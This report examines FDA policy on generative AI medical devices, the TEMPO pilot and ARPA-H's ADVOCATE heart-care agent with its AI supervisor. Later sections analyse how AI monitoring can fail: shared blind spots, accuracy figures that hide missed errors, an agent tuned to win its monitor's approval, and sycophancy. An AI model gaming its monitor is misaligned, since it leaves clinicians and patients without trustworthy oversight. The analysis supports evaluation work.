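The discussion paper considers devices built on a model that another company can update. The maker of the finished device would remain responsible for testing it. To help, the FDA proposes voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master Files", in which a model's developer would confidentially give the agency information about the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in health care, and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Device makers could cite the file with the developer's permission.

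Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive that the FDA does something similar for drugs. A company that makes gel capsules can share its ingredients with the agency without revealing them to the drug maker. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) noted that having a file would not mean the FDA had authorized the model for any medical use.

The idea's weakness is that it is voluntary, and the FDA mentions developers' "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics thinks a file could become a selling point. That may be true for developers who want medical customers, but a company with hundreds of millions of other users may not care much.

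Device makers can also negotiate a fixed version of the model and advance notice of changes. Innolitics has proposed rerunning a standard test every night to detect unannounced updates. This could reduce the workload in the earlier illustration, because a hospital would need to check the 3,000 notes only when the nightly test showed a difference. The test would still miss changes in behaviour that it doesn't measure.

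### Criticisms and comments

In its discussion paper, the FDA doesn't explain how to write design requirements for a device whose outputs vary, which Lenz thinks is a basic omission. Makers normally derive their passing criteria from those requirements. The FDA does suggest comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with the performance of "a median clinician in practice". This only partly answers Lenz, because a device could beat the median clinician on average and still miss more heart attacks, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable.

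Covington first complains that the FDA again failed to say which generative AI products are medical devices. The agency acknowledges that some functions now in use may fall outside its oversight, but does not say which features would exclude them. Covington also finds it unclear how the grid relates to the three existing device classes.

The FDA expressly left open the question of its legal authority. Lenz believes that the proposals for premarket testing fit existing processes but that those for monitoring may need new powers. Some legal experts also question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. This may be partly because states license doctors in the United States. But Lenz's view of the premarket proposals is persuasive, because competency tests would appraise a product, as the FDA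 already does, rather than a company, as the precertification pilot did.

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by November 2026, RAPS reported. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want developers, not doctors, to be responsible for how the devices perform.

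In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but says that makers and reviewers have no consistent way to place a device on them, so it asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It also fears that small differences in placement could lead to very different requirements, and that companies would then design products around the boundaries instead of the actual risk. The Chamber opposes treating a tool as riskier just because patients use it, and thinks the rating should depend on whether anything checks the output before someone acts on it. The FDA ranks patient tools as higher risk because patients often can't check the output, so the two positions are closer than they seem.

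The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability, and would prefer to test the specific tasks a device is meant to perform. The objection has some merit. A doctor who has passed the exams is unlikely to recommend aspirin for anaphylaxis, as Llama-3 did, so good scores in some areas may be weaker evidence of general ability in an LLM than in a person. But the FDA already proposes to choose tests according to intended use, so much of the dispute may be about the word.

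Binding policy could take a long time. Covington notes that the FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later.

### Has the FDA authorized a generative AI device?

The FDA had not authorized any generative AI device as of September 2026, a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive, and there seem to have been no reports of an authorization by early December. A few products have breakthrough designation, which gives the maker more help from the FDA and a faster review but does not permit sale. They include tools from Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners that interpret chest X-rays and draft the reports.

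Devices built on foundation models have begun to pass review. In September, Hall (2026) reported in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* that the FDA had cleared software that detects and locates abnormalities in chest X-rays. Older AI devices also perform this kind of detection task, which needn't involve generating anything.

UpDoc, an app the FDA cleared in December 2025, is a harder case. It tells adults with type 2 diabetes how to adjust their insulin under a plan set by their doctor. According to the law firm Steptoe, the company describes it as the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models". The LLM handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the app mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model, and lists no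 clinical study. The company instead supplied software documentation and tests of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely.

Whether UpDoc counts as a generative AI device depends on the definition. In its briefing paper for the 2024 meeting, the FDA reserved the term for devices in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". If the output is the insulin dose, UpDoc doesn't meet this definition. But patients can report their blood sugar by voice, and if the LLM processes those reports, a misheard number could lead the algorithm to the wrong dose. The FDA has at least made sure that updates won't gradually shift the calculation to the LLM, because the app's predetermined change control plan requires every update to keep the dosing logic deterministic.

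## Who should monitor medical AI once patients use it?

The FDA may come to rely more on monitoring medical AI after release. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the agency asked how to divide this work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It also asked about supervision by another AI system, and Warraich now runs a federal programme to build such a system.

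### Hospitals or developers

The provider groups that want the FDA to hold developers responsible for generative AI devices argued in October 2026 that developers are best equipped to evaluate them, Vaidya reported. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, asked for oversight based on risk. Muoio (2026) reported in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* that the AMA also published its own framework on 29 October on who should answer for decisions, actions and failures involving clinical AI.

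In *AMA advances framework for clinical AI liability*, the AMA announced this as a framework for liability, which is slightly different from monitoring. A court can make a company pay for an injury that nobody was monitoring for, though the prospect of paying gives the company a reason to monitor.

Hospitals had made a similar case in an earlier FDA consultation that closed in December 2025. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) asked for risk-based standards for vendors and developers after deployment. MedTech Dive reported that hospitals and medical groups agreed AI devices need monitoring but said this was the manufacturers' responsibility, citing the growing number of AI tools.

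The industry gave its fullest answer in the same consultation. Companies mostly objected to new duties rather than to having any role. According to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, they advised the FDA against creating a new oversight framework. The device makers' lobby MDMA argued that a locked model may need no monitoring after release, but one that keeps learning might need it. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), a trade body, complained that there are few protocols for who should monitor generative AI tools or how. It wanted FDA guidance without "burdensome regulatory mandates".

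MDMA's argument is weak for products built on LLMs, whose makers may not know whether the foundation model underneath is still locked.

The providers are right that only the developer can repair the product. The developer is also better placed to notice rare faults. Suppose an error affects one patient in 5,000. A hospital with 500 patients on the tool has about a 10% chance of seeing a case, and would probably take it for a fluke. A developer with 50 such hospitals could expect five cases, enough to suggest a pattern. But the hospitals have the records and see what happens to the patients, so the developer would learn of the cases only if the hospitals reported them. Hospitals therefore can't leave all the monitoring to developers, even if developers pay for it.

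A developer also has an interest in finding few faults in its own product. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates."

### A pilot that relies on developers

The FDA is already trying a version of this in a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), which lets some digital devices reach patients before the agency has authorized them for that use. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*, a manufacturer may ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorization, while its device serves patients in ACCESS, a Medicare programme for chronic conditions. The FDA may also waive enforcement of its rules on informed consent and ethics review. In return, the manufacturer collects data on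 how the device performs, and the FDA expects the manufacturer to apply for authorization eventually.

The pilot covers common conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression. A clinician must supervise the treatment, and the device must not pose a potentially serious risk. The FDA plans to accept up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas.

The FDA announced the first participant in its digital device pilot, the glucose monitor company Dexcom, on 22 July 2026. Cadence followed in August, and MedTech Dive then reported that Limbic and SonderMind had joined, making four. Two of the four products use generative AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. Cadence's product helps doctors and nurses adjust blood pressure drugs, and Limbic's provides cognitive behavioural therapy.

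The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for the uses in the pilot. Companies propose their own performance goals and analysis plans, and may report only every six months or so, which would be slow for a fault that harms patients within days. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* notes that the FDA can withdraw its leniency if safety concerns arise, but that the agency has not set how much evidence it wants or how long the leniency lasts.

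TEMPO could produce useful data on fairly low-risk tools, but an AI that manages heart failure wouldn't qualify because heart failure is not an eligible condition.

### ADVOCATE

Warraich is a cardiologist who specializes in heart failure. He joined the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a research funder within the US health department, in December 2024, according to ARPA-H's *Haider Warraich*. That was two months after the *JAMA* paper appeared online. He manages a programme called ADVOCATE, which has three parts. The call for proposals, ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), describes them:

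- **An agent for heart patients.** A clinician prescribes it, and it then deals with the patient directly between visits. It reads the patient's medical record and data from wearable devices, answers questions, arranges appointments and advises on diet. It may also start or change prescriptions by itself.
- **A supervisory agent.** This second AI monitors the first, and can stop it or call in a clinician. ARPA-H wants it to work for any disease, so that it could later supervise other companies' agents.
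- **Trials in health systems.** Hospitals and clinics connect both agents to their records, then randomize patients to the agent or to usual care.

The programme covers people who have heart failure or have had a heart attack. ARPA-H says it chose them because heart disease remains the leading cause of preventable death in the United States despite effective drugs, and because nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist. The choice also has a regulatory advantage, because "manages heart failure between visits" is a much easier intended use to define and test than "gives medical advice".

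ARPA-H announced the awards on 9 September 2026. It committed up to $33.7 million in the first year of a four-year, $62.7 million programme. Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc, the maker of the insulin app, will build competing agents for patients. Stanford University will build the supervisor. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will test the technology in their own and partner health systems.

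Not all of the companies intend to let an LLM decide on treatment. UpDoc will check every proposed action against approved protocols, using rules that clinicians wrote. Atman will combine an evidence-based decision engine with an LLM that patients talk to.

The call for proposals set out two development phases of a year each, followed by 15 months of trials. An outside evaluator tests the agents towards the end of each development year, and ARPA-H can then drop the weaker teams. In the first year the evaluator uses synthetic patient data. In the second, people interact with the agents, and the evaluator compares the results with those of cardiologists. These are some of the targets:

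| Target | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heart agent: serious errors | under 5% | under 3% |
| Heart agent: appropriate actions, such as prescriptions | over 85% | over 95% |
| Heart agent: appropriate triage | over 85% | over 95% |
| Supervisor: judging the agent's accuracy | over 85% | over 95% |
| Supervisor: judging urgency and risk | over 90% | over 97% |

The companies must apply for FDA authorization within 24 months of their contracts, or around September 2028. The large randomized trials, which will count hospital admissions, emergency visits, deaths from heart disease and serious adverse events, start only after that. So the first application will probably rest mostly on comparisons with cardiologists and on smaller clinical studies, without results from those trials. This is close to the trade that the FDA is considering, but it suits heart drug dosing poorly because dosing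 errors can be serious and hard to spot.

### One patient's weight gain

The patient, symptoms, drug and test results below are invented. The roles of the two agents and the clinician come from ARPA-H's call for proposals.

A 70-year-old man with heart failure weighs himself every morning on a scale that sends the result to the agent. One Saturday he is two kilograms heavier than on Wednesday. In heart failure, sudden weight gain often means the body is retaining fluid, which can put him in hospital. The agent asks whether he is short of breath, has swollen ankles or has missed any pills. He is a little breathless on the stairs and has taken all his pills. The agent checks his record and proposes that for three days he take double his usual dose of diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed fluid.

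The supervisor receives the man's answers and the agent's proposal. It has to assess how urgent the problem is, whether the proposal is accurate, how uncertain the agent's reasoning is, and what could go wrong if the agent acts or if nobody does. Suppose it finds that his last kidney test is four months old. A higher dose could harm failing kidneys, so it holds the change and sends the case to the clinical team with a short summary. A nurse practitioner calls him, orders a blood test and approves a smaller increase. Her correction then becomes training feedback for both agents.

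If the kidney test had been a week old, the supervisor might have let the change go ahead without involving a human. ARPA-H says the supervisor's main purpose is "to get past the current paradigm" in which clinicians review and approve a model's output before it affects care.

The hand-over is also a weak point. Holding the proposal back may not be safe, because the man keeps retaining fluid until someone answers. ARPA-H wants the technology for places that are short of clinicians, where a message sent on a Saturday may wait longest.

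### Who checks the supervisor?

ARPA-H has hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory as the outside evaluator for the whole programme. Clinicians will also review the supervisor's judgements by hand, and the trials will test the supervisor as a monitoring tool in practice. These checks are better than having Stanford evaluate its own work. But a trial that compares usual care with the agent and supervisor combined can't show how much the supervisor contributed. Evaluators could measure that by planting known errors among the agent's proposals and counting how many the supervisor stops. Kaiser plans to run the technology in shadow mode, which would be a safe setting for this test.

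Evaluators need to report what share of serious errors the supervisor catches, separately from its overall accuracy. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 changes, of which 30 contain a serious error, the 3% that ARPA-H's target implies if it applies to single decisions. A supervisor that approved everything would be right 97% of the time and would beat a target of 95% accuracy without stopping a single error.

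Suppose the supervisor correctly judges 95% of sound proposals and 95% of bad ones. If its mistakes are independent of the agent's, one or two of the 30 serious errors get through. Clinicians review about 77 cases instead of 1,000, and most of those 77 are false alarms.

AI safety researchers often object that a model and its supervisor may share blind spots. If half of the 30 errors had a cause that also misled the supervisor, about 16 would get through, roughly ten times as many as if the two erred independently. The supervisor's overall accuracy would fall only from 95% to about 94%, so the problem would be easy to miss.

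ARPA-H anticipated part of this objection. It requires the supervisor to be developed and trained separately, to prevent overfitting and "AI sycophancy", a model's tendency to agree. But the separation is incomplete, because both agents learn from the same health systems' records and from clinicians' feedback. Neither team may build a foundation model from scratch, and the call for proposals doesn't require the teams to choose different ones. A false entry in a patient's record, such as a diagnosis that an AI scribe invented, would mislead even two unrelated models. The rule-based checks at UpDoc and Atman should help with reasoning errors, but not with false records.

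Another worry is that developers will tune a system to pass its monitor's checks. The agent and the supervisor will be developed side by side for two years, and ARPA-H expects health systems to use the supervisor in evaluating the agent. The agent might get safer, or it might just get better at producing proposals that this supervisor approves. Clinicians would have to keep reviewing a random sample of approved decisions to tell the difference, which would bring back a little of the work the supervisor was supposed to remove.

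Stanford's three-stage design filters out unusual cases, screens the rest against rules, and sends some to a "deep-research auditing agent". It provides a rationale for each claim that people can inspect, which should make its mistakes easier to find. But ARPA-H received only one supervisor from its competition, so there is no other supervisor to compare it with or fall back on.

The FDA's role is unsettled as well. ARPA-H wants the FDA to qualify the supervisor as a Medical Device Development Tool, a category for methods that manufacturers use to assess their devices. The FDA qualifies each tool for a specific context of use, which is hard to reconcile with a supervisor meant to cover every disease. A system that can block a change in a patient's medication also does more than assess another device, so it may well need authorization as a device itself.

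### Is this what the 2024 paper asked for?

Warraich, Tazbaz and Califf wanted tools that evaluate LLMs where clinicians use them, without making clinicians do the work. ADVOCATE is funding such a tool, and its call for proposals says that safe use of these agents requires "dynamic locally-deployed monitoring tools". According to the show notes for *Building Trust in the Next Generation of Healthcare AI*, a July 2026 episode of the healthcare podcast The Big Unlock, Warraich thinks healthcare must innovate with AI and evaluate it at the same time.

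Developing the heart agent and its supervisor at the same time carries a risk that the paper's call for better tools did not. If the heart agent is ready first, companies and hospitals will want to use it without the supervisor.

The bigger change is that ADVOCATE would use monitoring to let AI act without a clinician's approval. Some scholars support that aim. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), Nicholson Price wants regulators to test medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, because it could then serve places with few clinicians. He has a point, because if an agent will often act alone, tests in which a doctor corrects it will make it look safer than it is.

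Warraich's description of the agent has become a little more cautious. When the programme opened in January, he told ARPA-H that it would "provide health care directly to the patient". By September he was describing a system "capable of providing certain care autonomously" and equally able to involve the clinical team. He called it a "clinician-extender" both times.

Health systems will partly determine how much the agent does alone. ARPA-H expects them to limit its autonomy and require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations. A cautious hospital could send every dose change to a doctor, but the agent would then save doctors much less time.
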